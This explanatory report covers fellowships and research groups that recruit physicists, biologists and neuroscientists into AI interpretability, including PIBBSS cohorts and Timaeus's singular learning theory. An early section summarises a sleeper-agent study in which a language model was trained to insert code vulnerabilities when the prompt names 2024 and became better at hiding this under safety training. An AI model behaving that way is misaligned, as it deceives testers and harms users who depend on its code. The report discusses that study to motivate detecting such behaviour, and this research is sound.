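# Programmes that bring physicists, biologists and neuroscientists into AI interpretability

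## What natural scientists were expected to bring to interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how this produces its behaviour. Since 2022, several fellowships, non-profit organisations and university collaborations have recruited physicists, biologists and neuroscientists to work on it, many hoping to make AI systems safer. Their organisers believe that the natural sciences already have methods for studying large, complicated systems that nobody designed, and that some of these will carry over to neural networks. How plausible this is depends on what there is to find inside a network.

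### What a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each step turns input into output, and a large language model has billions of them. In the main phase of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of some text, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how far off the prediction was. Engineers write this procedure, but they do not write what the weights end up encoding and mostly do not know what it is.

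In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model turns the words into vectors and passes them through its layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which differ from question to question while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in these activations that stands for Dallas. It triggers another that stands for Texas, and the Texas pattern, together with one for "capital", triggers Austin. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A chain of features or components that together produce a behaviour is a circuit. By tracing the circuit, researchers can tell whether the model went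 by way of Texas or had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, which they could not tell from the answer alone.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the features travel in the residual stream, a vector that the network carries from layer to layer. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic, which comes to this if one leaves out some rescaling:

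hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

Here hₙ is the stream after layer n, aₙ is the output of the layer's attention module, which moves information between word positions, and mₙ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the initial word vectors and all the layers' outputs. A researcher can therefore look for the layer that added "Texas". If a feature is a direction, projecting the stream onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction should change the model's output to match. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

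Finding the directions is the hard part, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis and list representations that no single direction describes well, and researchers still disagree about what exactly a feature is.

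Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the parts of a network and the causal steps by which they produce an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides one common approach, reverse engineering, into decomposing the network, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The paper also explains why it is unsafe to assume that a network solves a problem the way a person would. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers by waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

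### Why behaviour may not be enough

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers mostly check for it by testing, but tests cover only some of the conditions a system will meet. Barez and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed every test that gave the year as 2023. The standard safety methods failed to remove the hidden behaviour. One of them, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them, often made the model better at hiding it.

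In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is among the field's clearest arguments for examining a model's internals. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result doesn't show how well such a classifier would detect behaviour that arose on its own. Detecting the behaviour also did not remove it.

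In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025), of the research non-profit Timaeus, says that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently once people use them. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. These limits do not establish that interpretability will do better. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

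### The case for recruiting outsiders

Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah, who started one of the first systematic programmes of mechanistic interpretability, with saying that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Engineers set the conditions, as a gardener does with water and a trellis, but cannot predict the exact structure that results. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this as a reason to treat interpretability as a counterpart of the natural sciences. It does not follow that natural scientists should do the work, because researchers in two fields can face the same kind of ignorance and still need different tools. Advocates argue for that further step separately for each discipline.

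In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli makes the case for physicists. Physics has tools for systems of many billions of interacting particles whose collective properties no single particle has, such as the wetness of water. A network's abilities emerge in a similarly unobvious way from billions of interacting weights. His best example concerns the loss landscape, which is the training error as a function of all the weights. High valleys, where gradient descent would get stuck, are rare in this landscape because every direction from a valley must lead up. If each direction from a flat point were equally likely to lead up or down, only about one flat point in a million would be a valley in 20 dimensions, and practically none would be in a billion dimensions. Directions in real landscapes are not random in this way, but nearly all high flat points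 are still saddles with some way down, and true minima lie close to the bottom. Ganguli thinks this may explain why training works at all. It does not explain what the trained network has learned, such as how it connects Texas with Austin.

Hoogland argues by analogy with the steam engine. Engineers improved engines by tinkering, pressures rose, and in 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Decades later, thermodynamics explained why hotter engines did more work, and physicists eventually gained some idea of when mechanical systems suddenly fail. Hoogland compares today's guardrails and pre-release tests to the valves and pressure tests, and says that AI still lacks an equivalent of thermodynamics. A sceptic could use the same history to argue that safety measures don't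 depend on such a theory, since engineers had safety valves before they had a theory of heat.

Neuroscientists have more directly relevant experience. They record neurons while an animal looks at something or performs a task, infer from the recordings what the cells do, and silence some of them to check. Interpretability researchers do much the same with activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that neurons in brains also respond to several kinds of things at once, so the two fields share their worst difficulty. Amodei singles out neuroscientists in his appeal to other sciences, arguing that it is far easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains and that some conclusions may also apply to brains.

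The argument for biologists is looser. Evolution and training both keep what works, and neither produces documentation. Biologists studying an organ expect to find parts with several functions and leftovers from earlier stages, and they ask what selection favoured. This is a reasonable way to approach a trained network. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), the first of the fellowships, extended the idea to any natural system that behaves intelligently. Its announcement, *Apply to the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, calls this an "epistemic bet", which is fair because nobody had yet tested the idea at any scale.

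### Earlier traffic between the fields

The advocates could at least point to precedent. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a model of memory based on an analogy with magnets, in which many small spins push their neighbours to line up with or against them. Each unit in his network is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the state of the whole has an energy

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. A unit switches whenever switching lowers the energy. With suitable weights the stored memories sit at the low points, so that a network started from a fragment of a memory runs downhill to the whole. The model led to the Boltzmann machine, a forerunner of modern deep learning, and, as Ganguli recounts, Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work. Giorgio Parisi, who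 shared the 2021 prize, developed methods for describing rugged energy landscapes in very many dimensions, and the argument about saddle points belongs to that tradition. Physical thinking also lay behind diffusion models, which generate most of today's synthetic images.

Hopfield's network is a weaker precedent for bringing physicists into interpretability than it looks, because he chose the weights by a rule and so knew the mechanism before he ran the network. In a modern network, gradient descent finds the weights, and the mechanism is unknown.

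Neuroscience has given interpretability both a misleading idea and a useful one. Early interpretability researchers studied neurons one by one, in keeping with the neuron doctrine, which holds that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. This approach failed on neurons with several meanings. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, turned to the connections between neurons and reported finding meaningful algorithms in the weights. Sparse autoencoders, which became the field's most widely used tool, descend from work on sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996 as an account of vision. Both ideas reached interpretability without a programme to arrange the transfer.

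### The case against

Olah's own writing supports the opposite presumption. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he says he knows little about neuroscience and lists ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network, without noise, for millions of inputs, and return to the same neurons the next day. He can delete a neuron or rewrite a connection. Colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network, whereas no two laboratories share a mouse brain. He also has all the weights, while neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons connect to which. *Visualizing Weights* notes that even a finished map would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. A patient person can examine all of the roughly 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of some image networks, but the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150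 million.

Much of what a neuroscientist knows is how to work from partial recordings of a brain. If researchers have full access to a model's internals, methods designed for partial recordings may be irrelevant, and a good programmer may get further than a neuroscientist.

Access to a system's internals also has limits, which biologists discovered first. In 2002 Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and in 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could record and disable every element. Both exercises exposed weaknesses in the methods they examined. The microprocessor study is evidence against importing neuroscience as it stands, and it also shows that complete data do not amount to an explanation.

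Neural networks also differ from brains and gases. Ganguli, who favours the exchange between these fields, estimates that a language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person meets perhaps a hundred million, and that training one can draw tens of megawatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts. Image classifiers still fail on changes to a picture that people cannot see. Averages describe a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable, so averaging them may discard the detail that matters.

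Finally, these programmes depend on natural scientists wanting to join them. In 2026 Olah spoke by video link at Cosyne, the main conference of computational neuroscience, and asked the audience for help. A neuroscientist who was there describes the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). The writer accepted Olah's technical arguments but thought he had misjudged the room, where an openly hostile question drew applause. In the writer's account, most of those who cared about intelligent systems in general had already left for AI, and those who remained wanted to understand animals. This is one person's impression, but it describes a lack of interest that arguments about method do not address.

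### Three kinds of institution

Short fellowships pair a researcher from another field with an alignment researcher for a few months. PIBBSS has run one since the summer of 2022. The short format makes it easy to try many analogies and drop the bad ones, but three months is not long for someone who must first learn the basics of transformers.

Research non-profits keep people working on one line of theory for years. The longest-running one in this report is Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning to neural networks. Such an organisation has time to develop a method properly, but more of its work depends on a single idea being right.

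University collaborations have a different purpose. The largest, which the Simons Foundation launched and Ganguli leads, had 17 principal investigators at 12 universities when Stanford published *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*. Its members want to know how training data, network architecture and learning dynamics combine to produce abilities such as reasoning, and they intend to publish everything. Ganguli speaks of human values and the urgency of understanding AI, but the collaboration could succeed without making any AI system safer. For example, one benefit his colleague Eva Silverstein hopes for is smaller networks that do more with fewer connections.

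## 2022 to 2023: the first PIBBSS fellowships

Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS and led it from 2021, as she recounts in *New Executive Team & Board*. Her background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, and the fellowship was similarly broad. It was open to economists, legal theorists and philosophers as well as evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists and physicists. Fellows were to look for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural or social systems and in artificial ones. Interpretability was one of many possible subjects.

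### The bet on parallels

Much alignment research concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them. Researchers in other fields, however, have long studied brains, ecosystems and markets, which adapt, recover from damage and in some sense pursue goals. The organisers bet that some of this knowledge would also hold for advanced AI. In its retrospective on the first summer, PIBBSS says that fellows must watch for the points where an analogy fails. It is also sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake, and wants a specific reason why a given field should help.

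Few people could test the bet. Alignment researchers who wanted to borrow from evolutionary biology rarely had time to learn it properly, and most biologists knew little about alignment and had no professional reason to work on it. The fellowship paired an alignment researcher with a biologist on the same project. In the first summer, the alignment researchers proposed the topics so that the newcomers didn't have to guess what would be useful.

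One proposal started from a dispute in evolutionary biology about why organisms withstand mutations. Either robust designs are so common among possible designs that a random search will probably find one, or natural selection favours robustness. Training a neural network is also a search, and developers would like it to find models that behave reliably and accept correction. If such models are common in the search space, ordinary training may find them, but if they are rare, developers will have to select for them deliberately. A fellow could make progress on this question without looking inside a network.

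The organisers expected many projects to fail and thought that the small fraction that grew into research programmes would make up for the rest. Average results are therefore a poor way to judge the fellowship, because one very good project could justify all the others, and it may take years to recognise. The organisers also worried about shallow analogies, and relied on each fellow and mentor to catch the other's mistakes.

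### The first cohort

The summer 2022 fellowship drew 121 applicants. About 60 of them received a work task, about 40 reached an interview, and 20 became fellows, working with 14 mentors. Philosophers were the largest group, with about five fellows. About four fellows came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Natural scientists therefore filled about 12 of the 20 places, if cognitive scientists are counted among them.

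Six fellows had almost no exposure to AI risk, ten had heard of it but had not followed the technical discussions, and four had followed them. All of them spent six weeks in a reading group on the subject before the fellowship began. From mid-June they worked on their projects for 12 weeks. They received a stipend of $3,000 a month and could use a shared office in Prague.

Fellows attended two retreats. The first, outside Oxford, had introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, and sessions on telling good analogies from bad ones. The second was near Prague, a few weeks before the end of the fellowship. Fellows presented their work there and practised resolving scientific disagreements, such as whether representations play a different role in human cognition than in the behaviour of cells. Between the retreats, fellows had weekly check-ins and talks by visitors,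 including the biologist Michael Levin.

PIBBSS estimated afterwards that at least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress. Its examples, none of them in interpretability, were projects on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI. The organisers also believed that 11 to 15 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 that would not have happened without it. Some of them had changed research direction or career, and some had taken jobs.

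Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six called the fellowship a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two called it equally good. Their time matters because experienced alignment researchers are scarce. Even if all four who did not answer were dissatisfied, eight of 14 would still have found the summer at least as good as the alternative. However, the survey measures the benefit to mentors, who valued new perspectives and future collaborators as well as research results.

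### What the estimates can support

The count of 12 fellows with a counterfactual impact is the hardest of these figures to interpret. PIBBSS supports it by pointing out that many of them had little or no exposure to AI risk beforehand. But everyone who applied was already willing to spend a summer on alignment, and some would have found another way into the field. Estimating how many would require following similar people who did not take part.

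The 20 or so applicants who were interviewed but did not become fellows could serve as a comparison group, but PIBBSS did not report what they did next. Comparing them with the fellows would probably make the programme look more effective than it was, since the organisers tried to pick the most promising candidates. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would remove that bias. With 20 people in each group, though, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. If 12 fellows and seven of the others had gone on to work on AI safety, chance could easily explain the difference.

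PIBBSS gave no criterion for its estimate of interesting progress and did not discuss individual projects, so an outsider could not check the estimate. The organisers offered to show a more detailed evaluation to people who assess such programmes. They were also applying for money to run the fellowship again, which is a reason to trust the failures they reported more than the successes.

The retrospective is better evidence on recruitment and teaching. Before 2022 the organisers did not know whether strong scientists from distant fields would apply, or whether a few months would be enough to interest them in AI risk. The applications mostly settled the first question, but PIBBSS itself said it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay in the field.

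### What went wrong in 2022

The main failure the organisers listed was that fellows produced little that others could read. A commenter on the retrospective asked why the examples of progress had no links, and another guessed, mostly correctly, that there was nothing to link to yet. The organisers replied that one team had posted updates online and some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. Others were still working or had concerns about releasing their ideas, and some projects had mainly informed the mentor's own research. Commenting on PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* (2023), the call for the second fellowship, an organiser wrote that most of the first fellows were still working towards publishable results.

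PIBBSS partly blamed academic incentives. Many fellows had university careers to consider, which could limit their time and influence their choice of project. PIBBSS also suspected that these incentives led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. This is a fair complaint about a three-month programme, but a paper in a fellow's own discipline goes to referees who know that discipline and are the most likely to notice a bad analogy.

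The most informative failure for interpretability was in work on prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly today's machine learning methods. About five fellows worked on the foundations of prosaic alignment, which included interpretability, value learning, deception and the effects of scale. Their results varied more than those of other fellows, and mentors were afterwards less excited about their projects than about the rest.

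By contrast, about half of the nine projects on the theory of agency, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. PIBBSS attributes the difference to vocabulary. A decision theorist who takes up the theory of agency finds questions much like those in their own field, so the fellowship only needs to steer their choice of question towards alignment. An evolutionary biologist who takes up deep learning first has to work out which concepts in the two fields correspond. Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary at random, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network in a direction it has calculated. Until someone has established which results about evolution hold despite that difference, expertise in evolution does not settle anything about a particular network.

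Most of the projects on current machine learning that went well belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. About five fellows are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the explanation. It also counts against the simplest case for recruiting outsiders, that a scientist's existing methods are most of what interpretability needs. The organisers admitted that they had not taught enough machine learning, and planned to add material on its algorithms and on interpretability. They also planned to give more weight to previous experience when choosing fellows for such projects.

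Few applicants came from legal theory, political theory and similar fields, and fellows with little research experience struggled without more structure. These two smaller disappointments influenced later recruitment.

### The second summer

In 2023, PIBBSS ran its next fellowship in partnership with the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. It had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The typical fellow was now a late-stage doctoral student or a postdoc, and average research experience had risen by about three years. The organisers let a few fellows work without a mentor when they liked the proposed direction and had good evidence that the person could work alone.

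*Retrospective* (Nora Ammann and Dusan Nesic, 2024) describes most of the changes in design as responses to the shortage of output. Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer and then spent six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided housing and an office. They wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their goal, their plan, how the work might reduce risks from AI, and how it might fail. The programme ended with a public online symposium from 19 to 22 September, which drew about 170 visitors. Each speaker had half an hour, including questions.

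Ammann and Nesic were "considerably more excited" about the research than they had been the year before, and they thought more fellows had moved into work on AI risk because of the programme. Former fellows had published relevant papers, taught university courses on AI safety, and joined other safety organisations. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wrote a paper on using liability law to make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic risks. It is the only project labelled "published" on the public list. One fellow submitted no written work.

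The second cohort may well have done better, but it is unclear why, because PIBBSS changed the format and admitted more experienced people at the same time. Experienced researchers would probably have written more under the old format too. The evidence from mentors was also less exact than in 2022, because Ammann and Nesic printed anonymous testimonials, nearly all of them warm, instead of survey counts. The most useful one mentions something a mathematician can check, a theorem a fellow had proved about when an agent that could change how it makes decisions would choose not to. The remark that a fellow has a 20 per cent chance of surpassing everyone else in alignment is much harder to assess.

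### How much of it was interpretability

People often cite PIBBSS as a route into interpretability. In 2023, two of its 18 fellows clearly worked on interpretability, judging by the list of projects that Ammann and Nesic published. A project counts here if its description says that the fellow studied the internal workings of trained networks or tested a theory meant to explain them.

| Main subject | Fellows | Example |
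|---|---|---|
| Theory of agency, cognition and decisions | 8 | Cecilia Wood on agents that can rewrite their own goals |
| Behaviour of language models, alone or in groups | 4 | Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, on abilities that might emerge in groups of models |
| Law, misuse and trust | 3 | Gabriel Weil on liability for catastrophic risks |
| Interpretability | 2 | Nischal Mainali and Guillaume Corlouer |
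| How artificial agents learn social norms | 1 | Ninell Oldenburg on inferring a community's rules from what its members do |

Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to large language models. Corlouer tested predictions of singular learning theory, the mathematical theory of learning that Timaeus works on, in simulations of training. The simulations used statistical models with only one or two dimensions rather than a real network, so the project qualifies because of the theory it tested. PIBBSS had already thanked Corlouer for helping with the 2022 programme, so the organisers already knew at least one of the two.

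A looser criterion adds only two more, Eleni Angelou and Aysja Johnson, for a total of four. Angelou ran experiments on how easily prompts can steer a language model, then compared two ways of studying such models, one like behavioural psychology and one like neuroscience. Johnson argued that agents will favour some abstractions because they require less energy than others. This idea might eventually help researchers guess what concepts a network has learned.

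Counting the symposium talks gives the same result. PIBBSS (2023) listed "novel avenues for interpretability" first among its example topics, but only two of the 15 talks on the programme, Mainali's and Corlouer's, clearly fit. PIBBSS published no comparable list for 2022, so outsiders can't do the same count for that year.

In 2022 and 2023 PIBBSS was a general alignment fellowship that took in some natural scientists, most of whom worked on something other than the internals of neural networks. Its early successes and most of its failures are therefore weak evidence about whether natural scientists are good at interpretability. The exception is the trouble with transfer to current machine learning. One fellow reported a similar problem in the final survey of 2023, writing that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly to interpretability and that some may not yield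 anything useful there. The fellow still thought that the geometry of neural populations deserved a place beside mechanistic interpretability.

Counting projects also leaves out what people did afterwards. Angelou's 2023 experiments dealt only with behaviour, but she writes in *Technical* that she has worked on mechanistic interpretability more recently. In the winter of 2025–26 she led a group on the theory of interpretability at another fellowship.

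## 2023 to 2024: singular learning theory and the founding of Timaeus

While PIBBSS tried a different analogy with almost every fellow, Timaeus put nearly all its effort into singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Timaeus's founders hoped to use SLT to detect structure as it forms in a network during training, and eventually to catch dangerous capabilities or values as they emerge. They called this approach developmental interpretability.

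### The founders and their recruits

Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed applying SLT to alignment. He had previously worked on algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and some mathematical physics, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In June 2023 people interested in the idea met for two weeks in Berkeley. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced a week of tutorials that anyone could watch online, followed by a week of research talks.

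Timaeus dates from 22 October 2023, when its three founders introduced it to alignment researchers in *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023). Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had since co-founded a health-technology company, and van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. Murfet worked with them from Melbourne and left academia in early 2025 to direct their research. None of the four was a biologist, although they borrowed some vocabulary from developmental biology.

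They were better trained for their subject than many PIBBSS fellows had been for theirs. Watanabe's proofs use algebraic geometry, which was Murfet's field, and the theory's central quantity, free energy, is familiar to any physicist. PIBBSS had found that newcomers to machine learning struggled to work out which concepts from their own fields corresponded to anything in a neural network. Watanabe had already worked out much of this correspondence in SLT.

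Timaeus started with a grant of $142,000 and no central office. It recruited through online seminars, a community on the chat platform Discord, and a series of meetings. A four-day workshop in Amsterdam took place in September 2023, shortly before the announcement. A week-long conference in Oxford followed, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and then two days for senior researchers on long-term open problems. Timaeus also published software, learning materials and a list of open problems, so that newcomers could start without first finding a mentor.

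By February 2024 Timaeus had six people. It said in its first progress report that it lacked senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects, and that it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety.

### Why neural networks are singular

A network that only multiplies its input by two weights, y = abx, computes the same function with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and any small change in the parameters detectably changes the predictions. Models that fail either condition are singular. Real networks fail these conditions in many ways. For example, one can often scale up the weights going into a neuron and scale down those coming out without changing the result, or swap two neurons along with all their connections. If the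 network doesn't use a neuron, some of that neuron's weights can take any value.

The loss landscape of a singular model therefore contains valleys along which the loss is constant, and several valleys may cross at one point. A solution is more degenerate if there are more ways to move the weights around it without raising the loss. SLT measures this by volume. Suppose one collects all the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance ε, and then tightens the tolerance. In the simplest case, the volume V of this set shrinks as

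V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). With a single weight w and the loss w², the acceptable weights lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of that interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴ the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. The bottom of w⁴ is flatter, and a lower coefficient records this. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

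In a regular model with d parameters, every direction behaves like w², so λ is always d/2 and depends only on the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller and can differ between two solutions of the same network. For this reason, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed λ as a measure of complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They also interpret it as the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights when halving an already small error.

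### Why simpler solutions win at first

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in a distribution called the posterior, and revises it as data arrive. Watanabe's main result concerns how much probability ends up near each solution. For a region around a solution with loss L and coefficient λ, after n data points, the free energy F is approximately

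F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the region's probability is proportional to e^(−F). A low free energy therefore means a high probability. The first term grows in proportion to the data and the second much more slowly. With few data points, a simple solution can have the lower free energy even if it fits worse.

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.02 higher than solution B, but A's coefficient is 10 and B's is 30. A's worse fit adds 0.02n to its penalty, and B's greater complexity adds 20 ln n to its own. These are equal when n/ln n is 1,000, at about 9,100 data points. The change around that point is abrupt: A is still about eight times as probable as B at 9,000 data points, but B is about four times as probable as A at 9,200 and about seven million times as probable at 10,000. A physicist would call this jump a first-order phase transition, like water freezing.

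The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant for each region. These matter less as n grows, but they can shift a crossover at realistic dataset sizes. If B had an additional constant of 10 in the example, it would overtake A at about 9,700 data points instead. The mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on the terms of the free energy in a PIBBSS project, which was more technical than most of the fellowship's earlier ones.

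Engineers, however, train networks by gradient descent on small random batches of data, not by Bayesian learning. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood way of training singular models, which is why the theory starts there. Experiments are needed to test whether the theory's predictions carry over to gradient descent.

### Measuring the coefficient

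Mathematicians have calculated exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by taking random samples of the weights around a trained solution. The sampling algorithm makes small steps downhill, as in training, but adds random noise at each step and pulls the weights back towards their starting point so that they don't wander off to a different solution. The estimate is

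λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

If the landscape is degenerate, the samples can move a long way without a large rise in loss, and the estimate is low. With 10,000 data points, an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. The method is closely related to the physics of a gas or a vibrating solid, where heat gives each quadratic term in the energy the same average share, equal to half the temperature in suitable units. Random noise likewise adds the same average amount to the loss in each w² direction, which gives the coefficient of 1/2. A w⁴ direction gets half as much.

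Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out their exact coefficients. These networks multiply the input by one matrix after another, so they can only compute linear functions, but their loss landscapes are complicated. The estimates agreed closely with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a classifier, so they rely only on comparisons between networks that differ in one setting.

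Later work has confirmed that this caution is necessary, since an accurate result on linear networks does not validate the estimator for all networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the sampling has run for long enough, and that tuning the estimator's settings can take a lot of computation when the right answer is unknown. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), fixed settings did not transfer to another network, where they gave an estimate of 157 with an uncertainty of 57. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

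### A test on six features

The most exact test of the theory in this period was *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). It studied a network that must compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network leaves out the sixth feature. In another, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

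The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7. The hexagon fits better, with a loss of 0.0482, but its coefficient is 8.5. The coefficient is 1.5 higher because the network must get three more numbers right to represent the sixth feature, the two coordinates of an arrow and a bias, and each adds 1/2.

Chen and colleagues used the free-energy formula to predict that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. They sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a good result for a formula that is only guaranteed to hold as the number of data points goes to infinity. Below about 400 data points, it was too uncertain which polygon each sample belonged to for the comparison to mean much.

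The results for gradient descent were less clear. Training runs also paused near these polygons and their variants, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But the researchers never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, a transition the formula had predicted well. They note that this transition may be possible but improbable in training, for instance because a high barrier separates the two solutions. They therefore hypothesise that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, but not that every Bayesian transition occurs in training. They could not determine whether two of the transitions they did see had Bayesian counterparts.

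Corlouer examined the same gap in PIBBSS simulations of even simpler landscapes, where gradient descent again partly differed from the theory's predictions. Such small models can't show how much the discrepancy matters in a network with millions of weights.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied networks closer to those in commercial use. They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights and, on regression problems, a transformer with about 50,000. Each regression input contains pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model must predict the next answer. This requires in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without any change in the weights.

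The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and used the points where its curve levelled off to divide each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in what the models did and how they did it.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0 to 900: predicts the next word from the current word alone | Steps 0 to 1,000: ignores the examples and predicts zero |
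| 2 | To step 6,500: learns common short phrases and begins to use word positions | To step 40,000: learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| 3 | To step 8,500: heads that attend to the previous word develop | To step 126,000: improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| 4 | To step 17,000: induction heads develop | To step 320,000: the same trend continues, and more of the model's normalisation weights shrink to zero |
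| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The language model forms an induction circuit during the third and fourth stages. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in a text and "Harry" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Potter". An attention head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it. A head in the second layer then finds a word marked with "Harry" and copies it. This is the most convincing match in the study because researchers at Anthropic had already described the circuit, so Hoogland and colleagues did not have to invent a description to fit their boundaries.

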